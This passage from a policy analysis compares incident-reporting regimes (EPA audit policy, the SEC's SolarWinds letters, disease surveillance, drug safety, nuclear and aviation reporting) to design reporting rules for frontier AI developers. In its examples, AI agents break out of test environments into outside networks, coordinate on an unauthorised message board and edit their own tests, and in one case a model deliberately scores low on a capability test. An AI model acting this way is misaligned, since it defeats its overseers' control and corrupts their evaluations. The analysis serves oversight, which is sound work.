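Critics object that legal protection shields negligent developers. Suppose a developer could prevent an incident by spending $60,000 to isolate its tests from the internet. In the earlier example it would do so, because reporting the incident would otherwise cost it $95,000. If the regulator grants complete immunity, the developer pays only $20,000 to prepare the report, so it saves money by skipping the precaution. Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports fining developers that report, with the fine set slightly below the average cost of staying silent. It supports a full waiver only if other costs already make reporting about that expensive.

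The EPA limits the problem by taking back the financial gain from a violation and by denying relief for some violations. According to an archived EPA page, the exclusions cover repeated violations and those that caused serious actual harm or may have presented an imminent and substantial danger. Excluding repeated violations would suit AI poorly, because one model can misbehave in the same way in hundreds of tests, and a developer that had reported the first case might lose protection for the rest. A rule could count cases with a common cause as one incident, as long as the developer was fixing that cause.

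Another objection is that secrecy deprives victims and the public of information. The EPA opposed state privilege and immunity laws for years, partly because they limited public access to environmental information. For AI incidents, victims' interests are more urgent because their own logs may disappear within 90 days. A safe harbour can keep a report confidential from the press while making prompt notice to victims, such as a hospital whose systems an agent has entered, a condition of protection. The public's claim is harder to satisfy. Officials could publish an account of the failure without naming the company, but there are only about ten frontier developers, so readers would often guess which one it was.

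Protection can also reward developers for disclosing late. If a developer can claim it at any time before the regulator acts, its best plan is to stay silent until a journalist asks about the incident. The EPA gives companies 21 days to report after they discover that a violation has, or may have, occurred. Under the same limit, OpenAI would have lost protection in one of the two best-documented incidents of 2026, the Medicare breach, because it reported the breach at least 29 days after detecting it. Anthropic would have kept protection in the other, because it told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it.

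A fixed limit also has a drawback, because from day 22 a developer that has missed the deadline gets no legal reward for reporting. Reducing the protection in stages would preserve some reason to report late while still favouring early reports.

### The SolarWinds letters

In June 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, offered an amnesty alongside a request for information about the SolarWinds attack, which had become public in December 2020. Hackers, probably working for a foreign state, had inserted malicious code into Orion, a network management product made by SolarWinds. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Investigating Companies’ Handling of SolarWinds Attack* (2021) reported that the SEC wanted to know whether affected companies had informed investors properly, whether anyone had traded suspiciously, and whether private data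 had been compromised.

The SEC wrote to companies it believed the SolarWinds attack had affected, asking them to explain voluntarily how it had affected them and what they had done about it. Companies that did so would receive an amnesty if their answers showed that they had failed to make a required disclosure or maintain adequate internal controls, according to Skadden's *Recent SEC Enforcement Requests* (2021). LexBlog's *The SEC's SolarWinds Enforcement Sweep* (2021) adds that the amnesty also covered officers, directors and employees. This matters because the people who decide whether a company confesses may be personally at risk.

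Companies had until 24 June to say whether they would take up the offer and until 1 July to answer. Skadden (2021) told clients that companies that had learned of the attack before September 2020 were ineligible. The amnesty did not cover insider trading or selective disclosure to favoured investors. If a company declined and the SEC later found that it had failed to disclose or deal with the attack properly, the SEC intended to seek heavier penalties.

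The SEC changed all three quantities in the model at once. The amnesty reduced R, and the threat of heavier penalties raised F. The letter raised p, because each recipient now knew that the SEC had information linking it to the attack. The agency refused to say where the information came from, so companies could not work out how much more the investigators knew.

The answers the SEC (2021) published for recipients show how it addressed some objections to safe harbours. Companies had to make any missing public disclosures before replying, so investors would get the information as a condition of the amnesty. The request was also easy to answer for companies with nothing to confess, since a recipient that had never installed an affected version of Orion could stop after the first question. All recipients used the same spreadsheet, which made their replies comparable.

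Companies that had installed an affected version of the SolarWinds software also had to list any other intrusion by outsiders that had lasted more than 24 hours, however minor. The amnesty did not cover these other intrusions, which the SEC would consider case by case. This condition may have deterred the companies that the SEC most wanted to hear from. Accepting the amnesty benefited a company whose only problem was SolarWinds, but one with several other undisclosed intrusions would have given the SEC evidence of them and received protection only for SolarWinds.

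It is also hard to tell whether the SEC kept its promises and carried out its threats, because it is unclear whether any of the companies it fined had accepted the amnesty. In October 2024 it fined four companies affected by the attack almost $7 million in total for negligently making misleading statements to investors, according to Data Protection Report's *SEC Issues $7 Million in Disclosure Fines to SolarWinds Victims* (2024). The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from Recent SEC Cybersecurity Enforcement Actions*, the fines ranged from $990,000 to $4 million, and the largest went to Unisys, an IT company that had described its cybersecurity risks as hypothetical when it knew of actual intrusions.

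Jones Day's *SEC Dismisses Remaining SolarWinds Claims* (2025) reports that the SEC later dropped what was left of its SolarWinds case. Ignoring the SEC's 2021 letter may therefore have been less risky for a company than it seemed at the time. Such threats are less effective if companies expect policy to change before the regulator acts on them.

A regulator of frontier AI could copy most of this design. It would rarely know which developers had experienced a particular kind of incident, but there are so few developers that it could write to all of them. It would do better to extend at least partial protection to the other incidents it asked about, since its main purpose in asking would be to find incidents that nobody had reported.

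### Proposals for AI developers

Kolt and colleagues propose a liability safe harbour modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Together, these would give developers and regulators more reason to trust each other by reducing the legal risk of reporting honestly and increasing the risk of misreporting. They also suggest that independent auditors could help detect false reports.

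| | EPA Audit Policy | SEC's SolarWinds letters | Kolt and colleagues' safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The company, sometimes after an invitation | The regulator, with a voluntary request | The developer |
| What the company gains | A reduced or waived penalty for gravity | An amnesty for failures linked to SolarWinds | Protection from liability that arises from taking part |
| What it must do | Disclose within 21 days, correct the violation and prevent another | Correct public disclosures, answer on time and list other intrusions | Report under the scheme |
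| What stays punishable | Serious harm, imminent danger and repeat violations | Insider trading, selective disclosure and other intrusions | Negligent or deliberate misreporting |

Kolt and colleagues would limit the information each recipient gets under voluntary schemes. Competitors would learn how an incident happened but not how the developer had built or trained the model, and a developer could tell some government bodies about a dangerous ability without telling all of them. The government would receive the company's name, but reports to other developers could omit it, although they concede that readers might infer the name from the tests described.

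They also suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. Suppose the deposit is $10 million, and the scheme returns $2 million a year. With a 10% chance of discovery, the risk of losing the whole deposit adds $1 million to the average cost of hiding an incident in the first year. By the fifth year, only $2 million is left, so the risk adds just $200,000. By then, developers would have to renew the deposit, or the scheme would need another penalty.

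GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours for candid, early reporting. The same brief also calls for independent investigations of serious incidents, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that they have fixed what went wrong. These measures would answer part of the negligence objection, because a developer that avoided a fine could still be investigated. A pilot makes sense given how little evidence there is on AI, but its results would be hard to interpret. If reports doubled, the cause might be the safe harbour, better searches of old logs or more misbehaviour by new models.

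### When the most open companies get the blame

A legal safe harbour does not protect a developer from public opinion. A study of SEC investigations from 2002 to 2005 suggests how much disclosure can hurt a company. The researchers had data on investigations that the SEC had opened and closed in private, including those that never became public. When companies disclosed an investigation, their share prices fell and their chief executives often lost their jobs, even if the SEC took no action against them, according to Today's General Counsel's *Moral* (2019). Companies may have been more likely to disclose the investigations that looked worst, which would account for some of the difference between them and companies that stayed silent.

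The same could happen to AI developers. Suppose one developer searches all its test records and reports 20 incidents, while a rival of the same size searches a tenth of its records and reports 6. A newspaper that ranks them by the number of incidents will call the first more dangerous. If the rival's other records are similar, it has had about 60 incidents, three times as many. A regulator that publishes totals can prevent this mistake by stating what share of its records each company searched.

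Officials can make the same mistake when they choose whom to investigate. The Commission's planned proceedings concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both briefed it voluntarily in July. What their agents did may justify the proceedings, but other developers may conclude that volunteering information invites an investigation. An EPA official quoted by Toffel and Short said the agency had to avoid seeming to be "picking on companies who participate". The simplest way for an AI regulator to avoid that impression is to also investigate companies that volunteered nothing.

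## Evidence from medicine, nuclear power and aviation

American health departments have experimentally compared proactive and on-request reporting of infectious diseases, which doctors must report to them by law. Nobody has done such an experiment with AI incidents. In passive surveillance, a health department waits for doctors to report cases, while in active surveillance it regularly contacts doctors to ask about them. The names describe the department's role, so passive surveillance relies on proactive reports. *Infectious disease surveillance system descriptors* also lists a variant with "zero reporting", in which doctors file a report at set intervals even if they have seen no cases, so that the department can tell a doctor who has nothing to report from one who forgot.

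### Calling doctors instead of waiting for them

Doctors fail to report many cases of disease when nobody asks for them. *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011) found that fewer than half of cases were reported for 49 of the 53 diseases examined.

From June 1980 to May 1981, Vermont's health department telephoned a random half of the state's primary care offices every week to ask about hepatitis, measles, rubella and salmonellosis, and left the other half to report unprompted. The offices it called sent twice as many reports per patient, and their reports were more complete, according to *Comparison of an active and passive surveillance system of primary care providers* (Vogt, LaRue and colleagues, 1983).

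The calls were expensive. Active surveillance cost the department $19,271, compared with $2,303 for passive surveillance, and nurses' time accounted for $14,025 of the difference. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, included these Vermont figures in its guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems (CDC, 1988).

Several other health departments ran similar trials. Trepka, Zhang and Leguen (2008) reviewed the earlier trials and ran the one in Miami. The figures in the table come from their paper, *An intervention to improve notifiable disease reporting using ambulatory clinics*.

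| Trial | How officials asked | Effect on the number of reports | Cost per additional case (2003 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont, 1980–81 | Weekly phone call | 2 times as many per patient | $1,922 |
| Monroe County, New York, 1980 | Weekly phone call or weekly letter | 4.6 times as many by phone, 1.8 times by letter | Not given |
| Kentucky, 1983 | Weekly phone call | 2.8 times as many for hepatitis A | $883 |
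| Miami-Dade County, 2003 | One visit, then a fax every two weeks | 10% more, which could be chance | $1,278 |

Consumer prices roughly doubled between the Vermont trial and 2003, so Vermont must have found only about 20 additional cases for the extra $17,000 it spent. The value of finding more cases depends on what officials do with them. In Kentucky, 22 weeks of calls found nine additional cases of hepatitis A. Officials traced and treated the patients' contacts, which prevented an estimated seven further infections. The whole programme cost $5,616, or about $800 per infection prevented.

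The trial in Monroe County, which Stephen Thacker and colleagues published in 1986, suggests that how officials ask for reports matters a great deal, since a letter is much easier to ignore than a phone call from a nurse. Officials in Miami mostly used faxes and had the weakest result. They visited clinics once to explain the rules, then sent reminders and a monthly newsletter, and telephoned only the clinics that did not respond. In six months, cases reported by these 244 clinics rose from 110 to 121, while cases reported by the 199 control clinics rose from 78 to 80.

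The estimated cost per additional case in Miami is probably too low. It appears to count all 13 additional cases that the contacted clinics were first to report, but the control clinics were also first to report seven more than before, so some of the 13 would presumably have come in without any faxes.

Asking did not produce faster reports. The Vermont and Monroe County trials found no improvement in speed, and in Miami the typical delay fell by one day in both groups. This is not very surprising, because a weekly call can come six days after a doctor has seen the patient. But waiting for reports can also be slow. CDC cites a study in which officials typically learned of a *Shigella* infection 11 days after the first symptoms, by which time the patient could have infected others, who could have passed it on.

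### Finding a better witness

After the 1980 trial, Vermont made reporting compulsory for medical laboratories and began surveying all 23 of them every week. Schramm, Vogt and Mamolen found in *The Surveillance of Communicable Disease in Vermont* that laboratories then supplied the first report in 71% of 1,636 confirmed cases in 1986 and 1987, while doctors' offices supplied 10%. Surveying the laboratories, which had no patients of their own to protect, had become more productive than waiting for hundreds of doctors to report.

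Laboratories can report a disease only if someone tests for it. They were the first to report most intestinal infections, which doctors diagnose from a stool sample, but only a quarter of cases in a group of diseases that included measles, whooping cough and meningococcal infections. Officials need to act on some of these diseases before a test result is available.

Schramm and colleagues also asked doctors why they didn't report. Only 18% said they always reported. Of the rest, two-thirds had assumed that the laboratory would report, 40% had no copy of the list of reportable diseases, and 29% did not know that they had to report. A phone call solves all three problems, but a frontier developer that keeps an incident quiet has a different reason not to report, since it would be describing its own failure and could be fined. The trials therefore probably overstate how much a friendly reminder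 would achieve with developers, though they may be a fair guide to its effect when a developer has simply overlooked an incident that embarrasses nobody.

A doctor or hospital that reports one case may not report them all. *Evaluation of active versus passive AIDS surveillance in Oregon* (Modesitt, Hulman and Fleming, 1990) found that Oregon doctors and hospitals reported 56 AIDS cases from one year without prompting, and that a search of death certificates and medical records uncovered 29 more. Nine-tenths of the missed cases came from doctors and hospitals that had reported before. OpenAI likewise reported on the Hugging Face breach but said nothing about the German wiki.

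Neither doctors nor laboratories can report patients who never seek treatment. *The impact of diarrhoea measurement methods for under 5s*, a review of studies in poorer countries, estimated that counting visits to health facilities gives a diarrhoea rate 97% lower than surveying households does. No study had compared the two methods directly, so the exact figure is uncertain. Similarly, AI developers cannot report incidents they have not detected.

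Active surveillance is also vulnerable to budget cuts because it usually needs more funding and is often short-term, according to CDC. FoodNet, the US active surveillance network for foodborne illness, began in 1996 and covers about 16% of the population. It used to require reports on at least eight illnesses but now requires them on only two, according to *Relevance of social and structural determinants of health*. A duty to report usually survives such cuts because the reporters bear most of its cost.

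### Reports and records of side effects

Some side effects of a drug appear only after its approval, when many more people take it than took part in the trials. In the United States, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the manufacturer or to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but they don't have to. Manufacturers must send the FDA any reports of serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, so this mandatory reporting depends on doctors and patients reporting voluntarily.

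Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. General practitioners reported serious reactions more often than other reactions, but still failed to report about 80% of them. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was no lower than the overall figure. The studies measured the true number of reactions in very different ways, so 94% is only a rough guide, but under-reporting was above 80% in three-quarters of them.

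Even when only a small share of cases are reported, the reports can still expose a rare and striking side effect. RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, entered the American market in 1998. By July 1999, officials had received 15 reports of infants whose bowel had folded in on itself after vaccination. That month they recommended suspending its use, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Fifteen reports of heart attacks would not have exposed a drug that slightly raised the risk of them, because so many people have heart attacks anyway.

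Since 2007, American law has required the FDA to search health records as well. The FDA's Sentinel system leaves the records with insurers and health-care organisations, which run the agency's searches on their own computers and return summaries. This lets the FDA investigate a drug without relying on the manufacturer or waiting for a doctor to suspect a problem.

Sentinel's pilot programme helped the FDA interpret a large number of reports of serious bleeding in patients taking dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010. Doctors had reported more such cases than for the older drug warfarin. The pilot compared how often new users of each drug were treated for bleeding, and found no higher rate with dabigatran. In *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (2013), the FDA's Mary Ross Southworth and her colleagues suggested that doctors had been more likely to report bleeding from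 a new drug than from a familiar one. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients did find more major bleeding in the digestive tract with dabigatran than with warfarin, but also less bleeding in the brain and fewer deaths.

The number of reports about a drug depends on how much attention it gets as well as how dangerous it is. Counts of AI incidents have the same problem when volunteers search for traces of one developer's agents but not another's.

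Searching records can also measure risks too small for doctors to notice. A trial of about 70,000 infants had found no bowel problem with RotaTeq, a later rotavirus vaccine. Sentinel's pilot then detected about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants given a first dose, as Katherine Yih and colleagues reported in 2014.

However, Sentinel depends heavily on insurance claims, which doctors write to get paid. These claims are a poor record of medicines bought without a prescription, untreated symptoms and deaths outside hospital. Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg argued in 2015 that billing codes were badly suited to identifying side effects, and that similar databases had given contradictory answers to the same question. They accepted that a standard search could produce results in a few months. That is faster than a new clinical trial but slower than the 15 days a manufacturer has to pass on a report.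 Congress also expected gaps, and allowed the FDA to order a manufacturer to run a new study if it decides that neither reports nor Sentinel will be enough to answer its question.

### Event reports and questions to every nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires companies to report incidents unprompted and also requests information from them. Under 10 CFR 50.72, a plant that declares an emergency must telephone the NRC within an hour. It has four hours to report some less urgent events, such as beginning a shutdown that its licence requires, and eight hours for others, such as finding that one of its main safety barriers has seriously deteriorated. Under 10 CFR 50.73, the plant must follow up on most significant events with a written report within 60 days. The report must explain the cause, assess the danger, list earlier similar events and describe what the plant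 will do to prevent another.

These triggers do not require harm. Operators must report a fault that could have prevented a safety system from working, even if the system was not needed at the time, so some near misses are reportable by law. They can usually recognise such a fault because the plant's licence and safety analysis specify what each system has to do. If they later conclude that an event was not reportable, they can retract the notice. An AI developer with the same option would have less reason to delay a first report until it was sure the incident was reportable.

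The written reports take much more work than the phone calls. The NRC estimates on its form that each report takes 80 hours, compared with CISA's estimate of three hours for its voluntary cyber incident form. The NRC publishes both the notices and the written reports, so plants can learn from each other's failures.

The NRC can also question licensees under 10 CFR 50.54(f). Licensees must answer in writing and under oath, so that the NRC can decide whether to change, suspend or revoke their licences. Unless the NRC is checking compliance with existing requirements, it must first show that the issue's possible importance for safety justifies the burden of answering. This gives officials a reason to avoid demanding questions.

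After an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the NRC wanted to know whether American plants could withstand similar disasters. In March 2012 it wrote to every plant under 50.54(f) and asked each to reassess its earthquake and flood risks, inspect its existing protection, and review its emergency staffing and communications. Event reports could not have supplied this information, because no such disaster had happened at the American plants. Plants had one to three years to complete the flood analysis, depending on the site. In 2019, Bloomberg journalists who had read the correspondence counted 54 plants that faced flood risks beyond what their designers had planned for.

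An earlier request shows how such questions can fail. In early 2001, operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found and reported dangerous cracks in metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor. In August the NRC asked the operators of all 69 American reactors of the same general type about the condition of these tubes in their reactors, and gave them 30 days to reply.

FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, gave a misleading account of its past inspections. The NRC had wanted vulnerable plants inspected by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the cooling water. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear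 subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

The NRC had nearly every advantage that a regulator of AI lacks. It knew what to ask because another plant had reported the problem, it could compare dozens of similar reactors, and its own inspectors were stationed at the site. Even so, a false answer allowed the company to run a badly damaged reactor for several more weeks. The damage came to light through a physical inspection that the NRC had insisted on.

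Carmakers have also misled officials who asked about safety defects. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited unclear rules about which documents they had to hand over. The carmakers answered the road safety agency's requests in confusing language and denied that the faults affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the faults the agency had identified.

### Pilots' reports and flight recorders

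American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report safety problems confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports since 1975, an average of over 40,000 a year. They say it succeeded because NASA has no power over airlines, names are removed from reports, the use of reports for enforcement is limited, and the FAA worked early on to involve the industry.

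The legal protection is limited. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to ASRS within ten days avoids a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source, but the FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Operators must immediately report serious accidents to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board.

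This bargain affects which events people report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has good reason to file a report if a controller may have seen the error on radar, and less if nobody could have noticed. ASRS warns that its reports are voluntary and cannot show how common a problem is. If it receives 500 reports of one kind of error, the error happened at least about 500 times, but it could have happened 50,000 times.

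Flight recorder data doesn't have this bias. Many airlines routinely copy it from their aircraft and use software to flag events such as a landing approach that was too fast or too steep. International standards require such a programme for large airliners, but in the United States it is voluntary. The airline keeps the data, and the FAA generally cannot use what it receives from an approved programme to punish the airline or its pilots. The airlines that operate most American commercial flights also pool anonymised data with the FAA to look for problems that no single airline would see.

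Flight-data monitoring software flags every flight that crosses a set limit, whether or not the pilot noticed or wanted to admit it, but it does not show why the flight crossed the limit. The recorder may show that an aircraft came in too fast, while the pilot's report explains that a controller had kept it too high for too long. The software also misses any danger that has no set limit, such as two airports with confusingly similar names. Installing the equipment and employing analysts is expensive, but airlines recover part of the cost because the same data reveal worn engines and wasted fuel.

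Voluntary and mandatory reports together can be nearly complete when many people are in a position to notice an event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% filed by others. Bird strikes also tend to leave physical evidence, such as a dent or a dead bird.

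Attempts to copy ASRS have been less successful. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system for railways. NASA ran this one too, but its independence was evidently not enough to attract most railway companies. Only 23 of about 800 took part, and some of those left because they thought the system was ineffective.

### What frontier AI lacks

| | Disease | Drugs | Nuclear power | Aviation | Frontier AI |
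|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the information | Thousands of clinics and laboratories | Doctors, insurers and manufacturers | Operators of more than 90 reactors | Airlines, pilots and controllers | About ten developers |
| How officials define an event | Symptoms and test results | Diagnoses and prescriptions | Licence conditions | Rules and flight limits | Differently in each law |
| Independent witnesses | Laboratories | Insurers and hospitals | Resident inspectors | Controllers and radar | Victims and researchers, often by chance |
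| Records | More than a century | Decades | Decades | Decades | Mostly since 2025 |

An AI regulator could not usefully repeat Vermont's experiment because there are only about ten developers. If it questioned five and waited for the other five to report, one company with an unusual number of incidents could determine the result. The regulator could instead vary its questions over time, but each new model would change the behaviour being counted.

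Without independent witnesses, it is hard to tell how many incidents go unreported. Epidemiologists can estimate this by comparing two separate sources. Suppose developers report 40 incidents and outside researchers find 20, of which 10 are among the 40. The developers reported half of the incidents the researchers found. If they report the same share of all incidents, the total is 80.

The calculation works only if the two sources are independent. Researchers who search mainly where a developer has already admitted a problem will find more of the incidents that the developer reported. If 16 of the 20 incidents they found were among the 40 the developer reported, the estimated total would fall to 50, even if the true number were 80.

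The short record also makes it harder to identify a trend. Incomplete reports can still reveal one, but only if officials receive a reasonably constant share of cases, according to the CDC. For AI incidents, that share has been changing quickly since developers began searching their old logs in July 2026.

Definitions also take time to settle, and companies can exploit the gaps in the meantime. Wei and Heim give the example of state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Some companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole.

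Wei and Heim doubt that the ASRS model would transfer to AI. Competition may discourage developers from sharing technical details, and AI can cause harm in many sectors at once, whereas aviation incidents stay within one industry. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in AI companies. Wei and Heim add that cooperation as close as that between the FAA and airlines could give AI companies too much influence over their regulator.

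Wei and Heim's comparison of nine industries supports using several channels, since eight of the nine have official or industry reporting systems as well as independent databases. It is weaker evidence on whether regulators should ask for reports or wait for them. Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with well-established reporting systems, so failed systems are probably under-represented, and they mostly examine how reports reach an authority, not how authorities question companies. The controlled trials in disease surveillance are stronger evidence on whether to ask or wait, although doctors treating measles patients have little in common with AI developers.

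*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) notes that governments that rely on voluntary cooperation may hear mostly from the companies they get on with, while those that demand information need to know enough to ask for the right things. The NRC could write precise questions in 2001 and 2012 because its engineers had studied reactors for decades. The EU's AI Office had far less experience when it sent its first requests.

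AI resembles aviation more than medicine in that developers can record nearly every action their agents take, as a flight recorder does. Software could therefore flag events without an employee first deciding that they are worth reporting. Anthropic's scan of its transcripts for signs of internet access was an early version of this. But AI developers have no set of limits comparable to those that airlines and regulators largely agree on, such as how steep a landing approach can be.

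## When to report, when to ask, and how to combine them

Developers should report an event without being asked if it is urgent, rare, easy to recognise and known only to them. Regulators should ask about events that are frequent, slow to develop, hard to define in advance or informative only when officials compare them across companies.

Officials cannot ask about an event they have never heard of, so if only the developer knows of it, the developer has to report it first. Reporting without being asked works better for rare events, because reports of frequent ones would overload officials. It also works better for obvious events, which staff can classify quickly, while a vague one may take weeks of investigation before anyone can tell whether it qualifies. If officials doubt that a developer's reports are complete, they need to choose the questions themselves and put them to its competitors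 too.

A rough calculation shows when a separate report is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that an event is serious, b the harm that people could prevent by hearing of it now instead of at the next round of questions, and c the cost to both sides of one report. The developer should report the event separately if:

qb > c

Suppose a short notice costs $1,000 to write and read. If an agent is inside another company's network, q might be 0.5 and b $1 million, which makes the notice worth $500,000. If a model in training has edited a test it was supposed to pass, q might be 1 in 10,000. With the same b, a notice is worth only $100, a tenth of its cost. But if software can add the event to a list that officials can see, and doing so costs $10, the event is still worth recording.

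The formula describes what is best for the developer and the regulator together. A developer that expects a fine or bad publicity has an extra reason not to report, so it will keep quiet about some events that it should report.

### Four invented cases

| Case | Urgent? | Rare? | Easy to recognise? | Known only to the developer? | Who should start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loose on an outside system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Developer, within hours |
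| Stolen model | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually | Developer, within hours |
| Thousands of minor evasions in training | No | No | Partly | Yes | Regulator, at set intervals |
| Doubtful sign of deception in one test | Seldom | Yes | No | Yes | Developer lists it, regulator asks |

If a developer discovers on a Monday morning that a test agent has been inside a hospital's network since Saturday and is still active, it should tell the hospital and the regulator within hours. The hospital can disconnect the affected machines, and the regulator can warn other hospitals that use the same software. Officials may be able to do little to stop the agent, so the developer should call the hospital first and have someone other than the engineers send the regulator two sentences, while the engineers work on containment. It should not wait until the engineers have finished, because it may be wrong to think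 it has the problem under control. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July after dealing with one takeover, and its agents entered Hugging Face's systems four days later.

If someone has copied a very large file from a developer's storage to an unknown server, and staff think it probably contained a model's weights, the developer should again report at once. A thief can remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. Yet the American state laws require developers to report theft only if it causes death or injury.

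The best argument against reporting the theft quickly is that anyone who reads the report could leak the weakness the thief used, or let the thief know that the developer has noticed. The developer can reduce this risk by telling one security agency over a secure channel and describing the technique only after fixing the flaw. Sometimes an intelligence agency will see the stolen copy before the developer notices the theft, and then officials have to contact the developer first.

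At another company, a new model edits its own tests or works around file permissions 6,000 times in a month of training. Every attempt stays inside the test environment. In this case, the regulator should ask for totals at set intervals, in the same categories for every developer, because it would learn little from single cases and would struggle to find other reports among 6,000 of these.

But serious incidents can begin as minor ones. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and with a quarterly table officials would probably have learned of this only in July. The developer should therefore report an evasion separately if it reaches an outside system or if agents begin to coordinate. This helps only if someone notices the change, and OpenAI's leaders did not.

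The hardest case is a single odd result. For example, in one of 500 runs of a test for dangerous abilities, a model might score far below its usual level and write that a low score would be "safer". It may have hidden what it can do, or it may have failed and produced a strange explanation. The event is rare and only the developer knows of it, which favours a report, but it is neither urgent nor easy to recognise. The developer should keep the transcript, repeat the test and list the result as unexplained in its next summary. Officials can then ask other developers whether they have seen the same thing, since one case may be chance but similar cases at six companies would be hard to dismiss.

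The model may be on sale before the next summary arrives. If the developer is relying on that test to decide that a release is safe, doubt about the test has become urgent, and the developer should tell the regulator before the release.

### A short notice followed by questions

Cases like these, in which one side has to start but cannot finish alone, are the main argument for combining the two directions. Arnold and Llerena suggest a staged design for incidents in which fast, detailed reporting would get in the way of containment. Worked out in full, it could run as follows:

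1. The developer sends a notice that describes what staff have seen, whether the event is continuing and whom officials can call.
2. It contains the incident and preserves the records.
3. Officials close the case, ask questions or send an investigator.
4. The developer answers the questions and, once the incident is over, gives a full account.
5. Officials check the account against the records and warn anyone else at risk.

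Officials can ask specific questions because they already know what kind of event occurred. Arnold and Llerena, drawing partly on questions by the AI researcher Stephen Casper, list what they would have wanted to learn about the Hugging Face breach: how hard the test environment was to escape from, whether the instructions put the models under strong pressure to succeed, whether the models lacked safeguards that released versions have, how much effort it took to stop them, and when OpenAI would restart its tests. The answers, most of which a first notice could not contain, let officials distinguish an incident caused by a badly built test from one that would probably recur in ordinary use.

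The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill drafted in June, uses a similar design. According to PYMNTS, citing a Reuters report, developers would notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents, and the department would have to tell Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. The office of Rep. Moran, the bill's sponsor, describes initial reports followed by supplements as more information becomes available. Seven days would be too slow for the hospital, though reasonable for a break-in that has ended.

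The design can fail if the full account depends on officials asking for it, because a busy office might file the notice and forget it, especially during a larger scandal. It is safer to make the full account due automatically unless officials waive it. The deadline also needs a fixed limit, because a developer that has to report only after an incident is "resolved" could keep the incident open for months.

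### Periodic summaries checked against the logs

For minor evasions, the developer can report totals in a quarterly summary and the regulator can check them. The developer keeps a numbered register of all its agent runs and files a digital fingerprint of the register with each summary, so that officials can detect later changes. Officials then pick run numbers at random and read the logs of those runs themselves.

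Suppose a developer reports that its models evaded a restriction in 200 of 100,000 runs, or 0.2%, and officials read a sample of 1,500 runs. If the report is accurate, they should find about 3 evasions. If the true rate is 1%, because the developer left out four-fifths of the evasions, they should find about 15. If officials investigate whenever they find 8 or more, they would investigate an honest developer about 1% of the time and miss the dishonest one about 2% of the time. At ten minutes a run, reading the sample would take 250 hours.

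This check works well because the events are common. A random sample of that size would very probably have missed events as rare as Anthropic's break-ins. Officials can therefore verify totals of frequent events by sampling, but they still need individual reports of rare ones. They also have to agree with the developer on what counts as an evasion before they start, or they will mistake a difference in definitions for dishonesty.

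### A duty to report with subpoenas behind it

CIRCIA, the American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, requires companies to report attacks within 72 hours. If CISA learns of an unreported attack from the press or another agency, it can also ask the company about it. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena, and the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce it.

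The statute also gives companies a reason to report before they are subpoenaed. It generally bars regulators from acting against a company on information that came solely from its report, but it lets CISA pass subpoenaed information to regulators and prosecutors. A company that stays silent and is then subpoenaed therefore loses protection it could have had. The strength of this incentive depends on how likely CISA is to hear of the attack from someone else.

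Nobody can yet say how well the combination works, because companies have no duty to report under CIRCIA until the final rule takes effect. CISA missed a statutory deadline for the rule in October 2025 and a target in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), and then missed another in September. The White House is reviewing the rule, and its provisions and effective date remain unknown, as MeriTalk notes. Much of the delay comes from the breadth of the proposal. Companies and other commenters feared that its definition of an incident would flood CISA with low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

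Lawmakers could copy CIRCIA's design for AI, but extending the rule itself would not be enough because it puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffers an attack. It might require a report from a company in Hugging Face's position but not from the developer whose agents broke in.

### Records, attribution and someone to investigate

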